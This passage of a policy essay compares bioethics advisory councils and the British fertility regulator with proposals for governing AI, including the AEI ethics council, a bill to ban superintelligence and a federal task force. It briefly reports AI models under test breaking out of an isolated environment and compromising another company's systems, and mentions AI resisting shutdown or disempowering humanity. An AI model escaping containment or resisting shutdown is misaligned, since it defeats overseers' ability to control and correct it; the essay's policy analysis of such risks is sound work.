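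Many liberals object that a public body should not take sides when citizens disagree about what makes a life good. Defenders of the rich approach answer that the thin one is not neutral either, because a committee that approves whatever informed adults want has adopted the view that values are mostly personal preferences. The reply is fair, but Commonweal's reviewer complains that Briggle's book never fully defines "instrumentalism", his name for the outlook he attacks. Without a definition, it is hard to tell which committees hold that outlook.

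The liberal objection is much stronger against laws than against reports. A law based on one view of the good life binds people who reject that view, but they can ignore a council's report. An advisory council is therefore freer than a regulator to discuss ends. It gives up part of that freedom when it recommends a ban, as the Council did for cloning children, because people who disagree with its reasons would still have to obey the law. For cloning, the evidence about safety alone was enough to justify the ban.

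Kass's council also looked to human nature for guidance, which Mitcham considers its most problematic stance. Mitcham points out that the habit is widespread, since liberals tend to treat the natural environment as something to preserve and conservatives often treat human nature the same way. But for most of history it was natural for many women to die in childbirth. Someone who appeals to nature against enhancement has to explain which natural limits are worth keeping, and the argument will depend more on that explanation than on the limits being natural.

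### The charges against the Council

Critics accused the Council of being partisan almost from its beginning, because they thought Bush had appointed too many political and religious conservatives. Kass found the complaint somewhat hypocritical, since earlier commissions had excluded the right-to-life movement. In 2004 the bioethicists George Annas and Sherman Elias attacked the Council as a "neoconservative bioethics council" that was preoccupied with embryos and neglected drug prices, bioterrorism and access to healthcare.

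The cloning report is evidence against the simplest form of the charge. Bush wanted a permanent ban on both kinds of cloning, and the House of Representatives had passed one, but Beliefnet's *panel calls for temporary ban on cloning research* (2002) noted that neither of the Council's recommendations supported it. Members who disagreed with Kass could also say so in print. One of them, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, rejected most of the report's moral reasoning in his statement. He was also surprised that Bush had given a speech on cloning in April, with his opinions apparently fully formed, before the panel had voted.

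But a President can influence a council through its membership, without putting pressure on anybody. If two of the ten had been replaced by people who agreed with the seven, the Council would have recommended regulated research by nine votes to eight. Blackburn lost her place in early 2004, and she and Kass argued in the *Washington Post* about the change of membership. Annas and Elias's complaint about the agenda also matters, because publishing dissents on embryos doesn't help people who can't afford their medicine. The Council later reported on the care of the elderly and the screening of newborns, which partly answers that complaint.

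Brown's *Three Ways to Politicize Bioethics* shows that the word "politicize" need not imply partisanship. It cites Edmund Pellegrino, the Council's second chair, who distinguished politics as the pursuit of the good life from politics as the pursuit of self-interest. A council on the ethics of cloning can hardly avoid the first kind, but its members need not all be chosen by one person.

The Obama administration had a different criticism, that the Council's aversion to consensus was impractical, and Obama replaced it with a commission that gave more technical advice. Congress passed neither of the Council's recommendations on cloning while the Council existed. It also failed to ban cloning to produce children, although every member of the Council supported a ban. Legislators who wanted to prohibit both kinds of cloning could not agree on a bill with those who wanted to prohibit only this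 kind. This single case suggests that unanimity among advisers has little influence when the legislature is divided on a related question.

### Capron's advice

Alexander Capron, who directed the staff of the President's Commission of 1980–83, still prefers consensus. He argues that a commission's only real power is to persuade, and that it persuades better when it is unanimous. His best example is his own commission's report on life-sustaining treatment. Some members first believed that doctors must never withdraw such treatment. But they agreed that patients should be able to refuse it when it would not achieve anything the patients valued, and they changed their minds after working through other cases from that starting point. Courts and policy-makers used this report more than any other the commission wrote.

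Capron proposes that Congress create the next commission and the President appoint its members, so that both have an interest in its work. The commission would have no end date. France's committee, which is also permanent, has issued more than 120 reports under presidents of different parties. Members of Capron's commission would come from the public and serve staggered terms, while experts would work as staff or appear as witnesses. New members would join while reports were being written, which is disruptive but tests early whether a draft can persuade people who did not help write it.

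He also describes a power that the 1980–83 commission had and its successors lacked. When it sent a recommendation to a federal agency, the agency had to publish it within sixty days and invite comments, and within a further 180 days either act or explain publicly why it would not. Only Congress could enforce these deadlines, and the obligation meant little once the commission had closed. Still, having to give reasons makes advice harder for an agency to ignore, without giving the commission any power to regulate.

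Dresser, by contrast, came away from her years on Bush's council wary of consensus. In remarks quoted by BioEdge's *If Trump moves on bioethics, what kind of commission should he create?* (2017), she accepts that seeking agreement may suit policy work but warns that it can produce "a bland and anemic version of bioethics". She wants the next commission to include a wider range of political views and people with practical knowledge of the subjects it discusses.

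Capron and Dresser disagree less than they appear to. Capron thinks a good report can present the opposing views in full and still state what everyone accepts, which is roughly what the cloning report did. They differ over how long a chair should keep seeking agreement. On life support, the members had a shared premise to work from. Members who disagree about whether people not yet born have any claim on us may have no such premise, and months of drafting would then only remove the disagreement from the report without resolving it.

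### When members accept the premises and reject the conclusion

Members who settle their differences by voting face a further problem. Suppose a council of three has to advise on superintelligence. Amina thinks it may come soon and that the government should prohibit it if so. Boris also thinks it may come soon, but he would allow it because he expects the benefits to outweigh the danger. Chloe would prohibit it if it were close, but she thinks it is many decades away. Each of them favours a prohibition now only if two premises are both true, namely that superintelligence may come soon and that the government should prohibit it in that case.

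| Member | Superintelligence may come soon | If so, it should be prohibited | Prohibit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

The council recommends a prohibition if the chair asks for votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from the results, but rejects it if she asks for a single vote on the prohibition. Nobody has changed their mind or made a mistake, so the advice depends entirely on the procedure. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because they first noticed it in courts with several judges.

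The paradox is not rare. Each member can hold one of four combinations of views on the two premises, so three members have 64 possible combinations, and six of these produce the paradox. If all 64 were equally likely, it would occur about 9% of the time. For a council of nineteen, the same assumption gives about 24%. Real members don't form their views at random, so these percentages only indicate that a chair should expect to encounter the paradox.

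A better voting rule will not remove this problem. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of opinions each member may hold, count the members equally, decide every proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone, and always produce complete and consistent answers.

If the council votes on the premises, its reasons will support its advice, but Boris will be tempted to lie. He can defeat the prohibition by voting "no" on the first premise, even though he believes it. The minister would then read that most of the council thinks superintelligence is a long way off, when two of the three members think it may come soon.

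A consensus commission with these members would have nothing to report, since they agree on none of the three propositions. A deliberative council could print the first three rows of the table and omit the last. The minister would have to choose, but as one person she can have a consistent view, and voters can hold her responsible for it.

The council could also ask technical experts about the factual premise instead of voting on it, since three ethicists have no special knowledge of when superintelligence may arrive. If the experts agreed that it might come soon, Chloe would join Amina and the council would support a prohibition by two votes to one. If they agreed that it was far off, nobody would support one. The paradox would disappear in both cases, but it would return if the experts disagreed and each member believed a different one.

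Something similar may have happened with cloning. Blackburn wrote that over half the Council had no ethical objection to research cloning based on the embryo's status alone. If she was right, at least two of the ten members who wanted a moratorium had other reasons, such as Dresser's doubts about whether the research needed cloned embryos. If the chair had called a vote on the embryo's status and based the policy on the result, the Council might have made the opposite recommendation. But Blackburn was counting opinions from public discussions, and she was arguing for her own side.

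### From bioethics to AI

Several people have since proposed a similar council for digital technology. In *Is it time for a presidential technoethics commission*, Daniel Rockmore (2016), a mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked for a public forum on questions that companies were settling in their boardrooms. He imagined software that reads ideas from a worker's brain activity and stores them so that she never loses a good one. Such software would raise the question of whether an idea belongs to her or to her employer, and whether the answer changes if she had it at home. Rockmore insisted that the commission should not become an excuse for imposing controls.

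In his article in The Conversation, he mistakenly praised Bush's council for voting ten to seven to allow research cloning under regulation. The ten had in fact voted for the moratorium. One mistake proves little, but if even an admirer can misremember which side won a split vote, Capron has some reason to think that unanimous advice is passed on more accurately.

According to BioEdge, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni later asked President Joe Biden to revive a bioethics commission to consider genetic engineering, which Etzioni thought too important to leave to doctors and scientists. In November 2023, soon after Biden signed an executive order on AI, M. Anthony Mills argued for a council on AI in *A President's Council on Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis. Mills accepted that regulators have work to do, but he thought their vocabulary of safe deployment and fair implementation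 was too narrow for a technology that leads people to ask what a human being is. He wanted the council to include computer scientists and philosophers, give usable advice and be comfortable with disagreement.

Mills expected critics to call such a council both too powerful and too weak, as they had called Bush's, and he took the contradiction as a sign that the country needed such a council. The two criticisms may be compatible, because a council can be too weak to stop anything and still have too much influence over what people discuss, particularly if one side appoints it.

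The White House did not act on the proposal. On 23 February 2026 the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) launched its own nineteen-member Council on AI Ethics, led by Mills. Gervasini (2026), in *Council on AI ethics formed to balance innovation with human dignity*, reports Mills's promise that the council would not "forge artificial consensus" and would welcome dissent. The council is meant to serve parents, teachers and business leaders as well as legislators. Agencies are not obliged to consider its advice, and the President cannot dismiss its members.

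The council's nineteen members include an Air Force officer, a specialist in evaluating medical AI and the law professor Nita Farahany, who writes about mental privacy. Seven work at Catholic universities and three at AEI. None works for a company that builds the leading AI systems, which protects the council from one conflict of interest but also means that no member can describe from current experience how such a company decides what to release.

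### What the AEI council takes for granted

Boyd wrote the council's founding document, *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), with contributions from two other members. It begins with five assumptions. First, people become what they repeatedly do, so a habit matters more than any single use of a chatbot. Second, people depend on one another and become autonomous through their relationships. Third, they need some idea of what a good life is to act well, though the council doesn't presuppose which idea is best. Fourth, the council's members oppose "expressly transhuman or posthuman ideologies", and Boyd gives Sam Altman's company Merge Labs as an example of the ambition to merge people with machines. Fifth, a technology can become so familiar that its users no longer notice how it has shaped them.

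Boyd works mainly through stories. Calvin Alexander, seventy years old and nearly blind, was preparing for a parole hearing in Louisiana when officials told him that he was no longer eligible. A scoring system had rated his risk of reoffending, and since 2024 the state had refused a hearing to anyone without a good score. His clean record in prison couldn't help him. Boyd asks what is wrong here. If the problem is an inaccurate score, a better algorithm would solve it. If the problem is that prisoners lose any chance to show that they have changed, the state would need to let their conduct count. And if Alexander was entitled to have a person decide, no algorithm would be good enough.

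This work is useful because officials who hadn't separated those complaints might spend years improving the score. Boyd also acknowledges cases that go the other way. Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student, uses delivery robots, a chatbot that writes accessible mathematics problems and an app that describes what her phone's camera sees. She finds that they give her independence without taking away her dignity. Celeste, a twice-divorced 66-year-old woman, prefers her chatbot boyfriend to the men she has known. This troubles her son, and Boyd leaves that argument open.

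Boyd treats people's unease about such cases as a starting point for reflection, following Kass, who wrote of "the wisdom of repugnance". Unease can be a clue, but many people once felt it about interracial marriage. Boyd accepts that gut feelings may be better at provoking thought than at proving anything. He also cites a study of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They found potential for mild "disempowerment" of the user in about one in sixty conversations, or around 25,000, and for severe disempowerment in one of every few thousand.

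In her Hastings Center essay *Don't Settle for Plastic Flowers*, the bioethicist Nancy Berlinger called the document "thought-provoking, jargon-free, and useful". The title refers to a phrase that Boyd borrows from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre for institutions that imitate the personal touch. Berlinger disclosed that she had commented on a draft. She accepts the five assumptions as helpful reminders and does not question the one about transhumanism, so her essay is better evidence that the document is readable than that it can persuade an opponent.

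Berlinger also calls it a consensus document, which is a little awkward for a council that promised dissent. A founding statement sets out what members share, and AEI says they speak only for themselves, but the council has yet to show publicly how it handles serious disagreement. It plans case studies on uses of AI that dignify people and uses that degrade them. AEI's page for the council carries Boyd's document but lists no later report.

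### Advice on extinction

In 2023 Mills referred to "outlandish and sci-fi-like scenarios of technological apocalypse". Boyd also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI. He takes the danger more seriously than Mills but gives it only a few sentences near the end. He says some leading builders of AI openly want a superior intelligence to replace humanity. He adds that an AI system might not need to kill anyone, because it could lead enough people to withdraw from others and stop raising families.

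The council's method is poorly suited to estimating existential risks. The council plans to learn from the people AI has most immediately affected, but nobody has experienced human extinction. Unease is also a poor guide to probability, because people do not feel a hundred times more uneasy about a 1% risk than about a 0.01% risk.

The AEI council could help more with deciding what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose AI systems come to run the economy and the government so well that people live long, comfortable lives, but people no longer decide anything important and can never take control back. Nobody has died, but humanity may have permanently lost most of its potential. Whether it has depends on how much self-government matters compared with comfort, and engineers have no special ability to judge that. The council has already thought about what people lose when machines act for them.

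Its answer is fairly predictable, though. Boyd treats intentional action as central to human excellence, so he would presumably count this future as a disaster. An economist who cared only about people's happiness might call it a success. A government should hear both views before deciding how much to sacrifice to avoid such a future, but it won't if everyone on the council shares Boyd's assumption.

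### Speaking for people who want enhancement

Marta, a hypothetical healthy engineer of forty, wants a memory implant so that she can learn more languages and remember the books she reads. She does not want to compete with machines or leave humanity behind. The council could usefully ask her whether she would still make the effort to learn if remembering were easy, and how the implant would affect her friendships. At the launch, Farahany asked how a person knows that what she wants comes from herself, and Marta should think about that before she lets a company adjust her brain.

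These questions might improve her decision, but asking them is different from speaking for her. The council says it does not presuppose which vision of flourishing is best, yet it rejects a committed transhumanist's vision in advance. Marta's more modest wish may fall outside what Boyd means by transhumanism, but she can't be sure because he doesn't say where enhancement ends and the ideology begins.

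A private council is entitled to its convictions, and Boyd is right to state his openly rather than claim to be neutral. Marta can read the document with his starting point in mind and look elsewhere for the opposite case. A public council would owe her more, because it would advise the government that decides whether she may have the implant. The Senate bill defines a person as embodied, which might exclude her strongest supporters from the start.

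Kass's council is a better model here than what AEI has so far built on it. Kass opposed research cloning, but the report he oversaw includes a case for it written by people who supported it. A council that dislikes enhancement could likewise give Marta's side as many pages as its own and let someone who wants the implant write them.

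## Licensing authorities with power to permit or forbid

A licensing authority is a public body without whose permission an activity is illegal. It decides individual cases and can refuse permission, and people who go ahead regardless may lose their licence, pay a fine or go to prison. If Marta wanted a memory implant, a licensing authority could forbid her surgeon to operate, whereas she could ignore an advisory council's disapproving report and have the operation anyway.

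A licensing authority also has to reach a decision. Kass's council split ten to seven over research cloning and printed both arguments, but a clinic that applies to treat a patient needs to know whether it may go ahead. Most licensing authorities avoid hard moral questions because they check only safety or competence, as those that license pilots and pharmacists do. The best-known exception regulates fertility treatment in Britain, and people who want ethical decisions to have legal force often propose copying it.

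### Warnock and the British authority

Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in 1978. Four years later, the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should let doctors and researchers do with embryos outside the body. In their 1984 report, the sixteen members considered how people ought to treat an embryo and left aside the question of when it becomes a person. The majority would allow research for up to fourteen days after fertilisation, about when the body's future axis appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Three members published a dissent opposing all research on embryos.

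A limit of thirteen or fifteen days would have been about as easy to defend. Warnock thought it mattered more that the limit be a definite number of days, which scientists could count and inspectors could check.

The committee also recommended a licensing authority, which Parliament took six years to create. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids some acts, such as keeping an embryo in a laboratory beyond the fourteen-day limit, even with a licence. The penalty is up to ten years in prison. Other acts, such as creating an embryo outside the body, are legal only with a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA).

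The HFEA licenses and inspects clinics, and by law its chair can't be a doctor or an embryo researcher. According to HFEA (2025), licence fees, charges on IVF treatments and a small government grant pay for its work. Much of its income therefore depends on the activity it supervises, which gives it some reason not to discourage treatment.

A licensing authority can also reconsider what it has permitted. HFEA (2026) describes a review of more than 2,000 inherited conditions for which clinics may test embryos. As medicine improves, some of these may no longer be serious enough to meet the legal threshold.

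### Mitochondrial donation, from consultation to births

Mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, contain a small amount of their own DNA, and children inherit it from their mothers. Faults in it can cause blindness, heart failure or death in childhood. To prevent this, an embryologist can remove the nuclear DNA from a donor's fertilised egg and replace it with the nuclear DNA from the parents' fertilised egg. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter would pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children.

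The HFEA gave a group at Newcastle University a research licence in 2005, according to *Relatively (im) material*, a study of how the law treats genetic relatedness. Treating patients was still illegal, but in 2008 Parliament amended the Act so that ministers could later permit it by regulation if both houses agreed.

In autumn 2012 the HFEA consulted the public through workshops, a survey and open meetings. *A national perspective on prenatal testing for mitochondrial disease* gives March 2013 as the date of the HFEA's advice to the government. The HFEA reported general support for the treatment, provided it was safe enough. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48.

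After the vote, the HFEA still had to decide whether the method was ready before anyone could be treated. It approved what BioNews calls "cautious clinical" use. It licensed the Newcastle clinic in 2017 and approved the first patients in 2018, according to RTÉ. A committee still decides each application separately.

The first births became public through a freedom-of-information request from the *Guardian*. The HFEA confirmed that fewer than five children had been born by April 2023 but withheld details that might identify them, according to Science Chronicle's *U.K. sees success in mitochondrial replacement therapy*.

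The clinic published its results in July 2025, twenty years after the research licence. *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) describes eight children, all healthy at birth. Five had no detectable trace of the mother's faulty DNA, and the other three had levels too low to cause disease. One child developed an irregular heartbeat, which responded to treatment, and another had a form of epilepsy that went away by itself. The doctors could not establish whether the procedure caused either problem.

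Eight children are too few to show that the method is safe. Even if it seriously harmed 30% of children, there would be about a 6% chance (0.7⁸) that all eight would avoid serious harm. An authority that approves one family at a time, and requires the clinic to offer follow-up, can at least stop granting approvals when harm appears.

The HFEA had approved all 32 of the applications it had decided, but this can't show what it would do with a weak application, because most women never got as far as applying. Doctors had referred 196 women to the programme. Many withdrew or became pregnant naturally, and McFarland and colleagues offered 36 others a test for selecting healthy embryos without a donor. In a different kind of case in 2002, the HFEA refused to let a British couple select an embryo whose tissue would match their sick son's. The couple went to a clinic in Chicago instead, and two years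 later the HFEA relaxed its policy.

### An American version

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, a member of Kass's council, wanted a similar authority in the United States. He developed the plan with Franco Furger, a Swiss technology consultant, and presented a draft to the council in December 2004. He and Furger published the final version, *Beyond Bioethics*, in 2006.

The transcript of that meeting, the President's Council on Bioethics' *Session 4* (2004), records Fukuyama's argument that scientists and the biomedical industry accepted bioethics commissions in the 1970s to stave off formal regulation. He called the result "essentially toothless advisory commissions". His history fits poorly with Montgomery's account of doctors who told Congress that outsiders were not competent to judge them. But he was right that a commission could not stop a clinic. He pointed out that no American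 law prevented a clinic from fusing two embryos to produce a child with four biological parents.

Fukuyama did not think existing agencies could fill the gap. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges whether drugs, devices and biological products are safe and effective. It had claimed authority over cloning by classing a human embryo as a biological product, but many lawyers doubted that a court would agree. The National Institutes of Health can attach ethical conditions only to research that the federal government funds. Fukuyama also thought that officials who had spent their careers on safety data would find it hard to weigh moral arguments.

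He wanted Congress to settle the largest question, the moral status of the embryo, and leave narrower ones to the agency. He called legislating on each technique "a big hammer". Legislators have little time or expertise for questions such as whether parents may have a child to provide bone marrow for a sibling.

The agency would cover assisted reproduction and research on human embryos. The law would ban cloning to produce children, human-animal hybrids made for reproduction, heritable genetic changes, patents on embryos, and techniques that alter a child's genetic relationship to a mother and a father. The agency would decide cases in areas that remained legal, such as embryo testing, sex selection, research cloning and the sale of eggs. It would put the well-being of children above infertile couples' access to treatment, and favour therapy over enhancement, which would remain legal but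 face higher barriers.

American agencies normally publish a draft rule and invite comments. Fukuyama thought the comments came too late to change much, and that the process gave too much weight to organised groups with more extreme views than the public. He cited a 2004 poll in which 72% of Americans supported stem-cell research on spare embryos and 13% opposed it, although Congress was deadlocked. He and Furger proposed a couple of dozen or more panels of ordinary citizens, who would learn about a technology and discuss it for a couple of days. A "consultative college" would continue the discussion online. The commissioners would listen to both, then use their own judgement.

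Other members of the council raised objections. The political scientist James Q. Wilson supported a regulator but preferred one with a single head. He said that American agencies run by commissions had mostly failed, because Presidents fill them with people from the industry and nobody can be held responsible. Fukuyama conceded that a single head might be better, but said it would make moral decisions depend on one appointee. The philosopher Alfonso Gómez-Lobo asked why Congress should delegate decisions about human life at all. Fukuyama answered that the country had already delegated them to the market. Kass feared that the commissioners would act as "a high-class National Opinion Research Center", measuring public opinion when they should be judging what was right.

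### The replies

The Hastings Center Report, a bioethics journal, published the essay *A Proposal for Modernizing the Regulation of Human Biotechnologies* (Furger and Fukuyama, 2007) alongside four replies. James Fossett thought regulation would be more likely and better at the state level. Leonard Fleck wanted stronger public involvement. John Robertson, in *The Virtues of Muddling Through*, preferred to keep the existing arrangements. Josephine Johnston examined the idea that children have a right to conventional genetic parents.

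Events in Canada, whose new agency had been one of Fukuyama's two models, gave some support to Fossett's point. Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that much of the underlying law fell under provincial jurisdiction, and the federal government closed the agency two years later.

Some readers who wrote to the journal agreed with the plan in principle but thought Congress would never carry it out. The abortion dispute had already destroyed the congressional ethics committee whose board could not fill a vacancy. Another reader asked what should happen if the agency consults the public and then decides against its wishes. Furger and Fukuyama had left this unclear, and it matters because panel participants may feel cheated if the commissioners overrule them.

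Ronald Bailey made a further-reaching, libertarian objection in *Medievalizing Biotech Regulation*, published in Reason in March 2007. He argued that no disaster had made the agency necessary and that officials had no right to decide what kind of children people may have. He recalled that American governments had once banned contraceptives and forcibly sterilised some 66,000 people. He also rejected Fukuyama's claim that strict regulation had helped British stem-cell research. A British newspaper had just quoted the director of the Newcastle fertility clinic comparing the regulation of her work to "barbed wire".

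Bailey's history is a good reason to distrust officials who want to control reproduction. But leaving every decision to parents doesn't remove the problem, because they also choose for someone else, a child who can't agree to an untested procedure. His clinic example is also less convincing in hindsight, because Newcastle later introduced mitochondrial donation under the same regulator. Richard Hayes of the Center for Genetics and Society had the opposite worry. In a passage quoted in *CGS's Hayes on Fukuyama and Furger* (Reynolds 2007), he warned that under weak oversight the most privileged would use these technologies disproportionately and inequality would grow.

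The United States never created the agency, so the political sceptics have been right so far. The case of mitochondrial donation partly supports Fukuyama's complaint about Congress. Since late 2015, Congress has used a clause in the annual budget to stop the FDA from considering applications to make heritable changes to embryos, and the FDA has applied this to mitochondrial donation. But Fukuyama and Furger's proposed ban on heritable changes would probably have forbidden the treatment too. A fixed prohibition is clear and hard for an industry to weaken, but somebody must be able to revisit it, as the British Parliament did in 2008 and 2015.

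### Whether the model fits superintelligence

Verity Harding, who once led policy work at the AI company DeepMind, thinks AI needs something like the Warnock process. In her book *AI Needs You* (2024), she presents it as evidence that a democracy can set limits on a frightening technology without destroying it. Warnock's members worked out a compromise that politicians could turn into law, and the fourteen-day limit made it clear to scientists and investors what research was allowed.

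The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno comes closer to proposing a licence. In the Hastings Center's *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*, he observes that many rules cover experiments that might accidentally produce a "smart" laboratory animal, but none covers engineering that might produce a machine more intelligent than people. He suggests that companies assess the implications before each critical step, much as drug companies submit trials for advance review, with a public agency checking that they do. He adds that "a recall may be beside the point" after a superhuman machine exists.

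Harding's case depends on how closely AI resembles embryo research. The two differ in ways that matter to a licensing authority.

| Point of comparison | Fertility medicine in Britain | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of licensees | Dozens of clinics, and only one for mitochondrial donation | At present, a few companies with enough money and computing power |
| Visibility | Inspectors can count embryos and days | Data centres are easy to see, but the abilities of the software in them are not |
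| Reversibility of a mistake | Serious for a family, but the authority can refuse the next case | Possibly permanent for everyone |
| Movement abroad | Patients travel, and the effects stay mostly within their families | Developers move, and the danger can still reach the country they left |
| Pace | Twenty years from research licence to published births | New models every few months |

One argument for licensing AI is that there would be so few licensees that a few inspectors could follow every major project, at least until cheaper computing lets many more companies attempt such projects. But a regulator with five licensees depends on them for most of its knowledge, and they can afford to hire its best staff. Wilson's worry about commissions full of industry people would apply more strongly.

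A larger problem is that nobody can measure how close an AI system is to superintelligence in the way an embryo researcher can count the days to the 14-day limit. A company may discover an ability only after training the system. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). This happened before release, so an authority that licensed only the sale of finished products would have been too late.

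The strongest argument against licensing concerns mistakes that nobody can correct. Suppose an authority is very competent and wrongly approves only one dangerous application in a hundred. If it receives fifty dangerous applications from fertility clinics, it should expect half a mistake on average, and each mistake would harm one family. If each of the fifty applications were for an AI system that would destroy humanity, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of approving at least one would be

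1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

With five applications, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be about 5%. To keep that chance below one in a thousand over fifty applications, the authority could wrongly approve no more than about one in 50,000. It could never show that it was this reliable, because that would take tens of thousands of cases. The HFEA can start with a few families and learn from the results, but an authority for superintelligence might not survive its first mistake to learn from it.

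Patients and doctors who go abroad weaken fertility regulation but do not defeat it. The first child from a form of mitochondrial donation was born in 2016 after a New York doctor carried out the transfer in Mexico. That affected one family, and the HFEA continued to supervise British clinics. If an AI company moved to a country without a regulator and built a dangerous system there, people at home would still be in danger and their own authority could do nothing about it. A national licence for superintelligence therefore depends on other countries having similar rules. Fukuyama thought in 2004 that countries should make their own rules for biotechnology before agreeing international ones, but that order is much riskier for superintelligence, where a single exception could be fatal.

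A slow authority can regulate a fast-moving technology only if developers have to wait for its permission. Under the 1990 Act, for example, a new treatment is illegal until the HFEA permits it. But waiting does more harm to developers who are in a race. British clinics lost little when mitochondrial donation took ten years to get from a vote to published results, whereas an AI company that waited ten years would probably no longer exist.

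These differences suggest applying the two parts of the British Act to different systems. A licensing authority seems reasonable for advanced AI whose failures people could survive and study. Superintelligence belongs with the activities that no licence can permit, at least until somebody can show in advance that a particular system is safe. The authority would still have to recognise when a system was approaching the limit, and Warnock's example helps least with that task.

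### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a similar division in the bill they unveiled on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence and would create a cabinet-level agency for other advanced AI. The agency would monitor leading systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to twenty years, and a court could force a company to dissolve.

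The summary's definition of superintelligence is much broader than the usual one. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A system about as good as an ordinary office worker at writing, translation and programming might qualify, and some existing products arguably do. The sponsors' press release, reposted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. A company could therefore be subject to dissolution under the summary's wording but legal under the press release's. The summary's definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That ability is closer to the actual worry, but it is hard to test for safely.

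The bill would pause advanced AI development until the new agency was running and had clear rules. In Britain, by contrast, embryo research continued under a voluntary body while Parliament considered Warnock's report. Companies that can keep working usually benefit when a government is slow to write rules, but under a pause they would want the agency to open quickly. They might also press it to adopt weak rules. But a senator who opposed AI could prolong the pause by delaying confirmation of the agency's head.

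Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill. One of them, the DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said in a statement that the "most likely outcome" of the current path was an existential catastrophe, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements, which the signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and others have promoted.

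Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill by mid-November 2026. Republicans controlled both when Sanders and Casar introduced it, but on 3 November the Democrats won control of both, with at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 252 of the 435 House seats, according to early counts in Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, which sits from January. Its prospects have improved, but most bills need sixty votes to advance in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Many Democrats may also want a milder bill.

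### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its known tasks are to coordinate federal policy and give advice, not to regulate. It has 120 days, until around February 2027, to report on the risks and benefits of AI and on what the government should do.

Trump did not say what powers the group would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted after the announcement. Under its reported charter, the group would consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Neither account describes a power to refuse permission to train or release a model, or to punish a company that ignored the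 group. By the definitions used here, the group is closer to an advisory body than to a licensing authority, although its subject is wider than ethics.

The group does have influence that an ordinary commission lacks, because its members include Vice President JD Vance and the heads of agencies with legal powers. One vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, runs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court for deceiving consumers. But suing after the harm has happened can't replace requiring companies to get permission beforehand. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that Congress had not authorised the group.

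RedState, a conservative outlet, reports in *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) that at its first meeting, in mid-October, the group adopted its charter and asked the President's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a related task force. Its jobs include coordinating investigations and advising on legislation that would promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors can use the task force to enforce existing law, but it cannot grant or withhold licences.

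The Force could still recommend a licensing authority in its report, but Clayton seems unlikely to favour one. He expects oversight to develop through dialogue with the companies, as he says it did in finance. He also told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

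## International scientific panels and treaty bodies

An American licensing authority could close a data centre in Texas but not one in Shenzhen. A national ethics commission has a similar limit, since it advises only its own government. These limits matter partly because a government that answers only to its own citizens may not have good reason to stop dangerous projects at home.

Suppose an AI project would earn its home country €100 billion but has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost that country and nine others €2 trillion each. The expected loss from an accident is €20 billion per country. The home country therefore has an expected net gain of €80 billion, while the ten countries together have an expected net loss of €100 billion. A national commission that considered only its own citizens would advise the government to approve the project.

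Let *b* be the benefit to the home country, *p* the probability of an accident, *L* the loss to each country and *n* the number of countries affected. The project is good for its home country and bad for the world when

*pL* < *b* < *npL*.

If the accident would kill everyone, *L* is so large that the home country should refuse for its own sake. But its government may think *p* is close to zero, or it may expect a rival to build the same system anyway. If the danger comes from whichever system arrives first, a country that refuses alone gives up the benefit and leaves its citizens in almost as much danger as before. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) observe in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that politicians already cite national competitiveness as a reason not to regulate AI, and say this pressure may grow as AI improves.

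### Reporting facts and making rules

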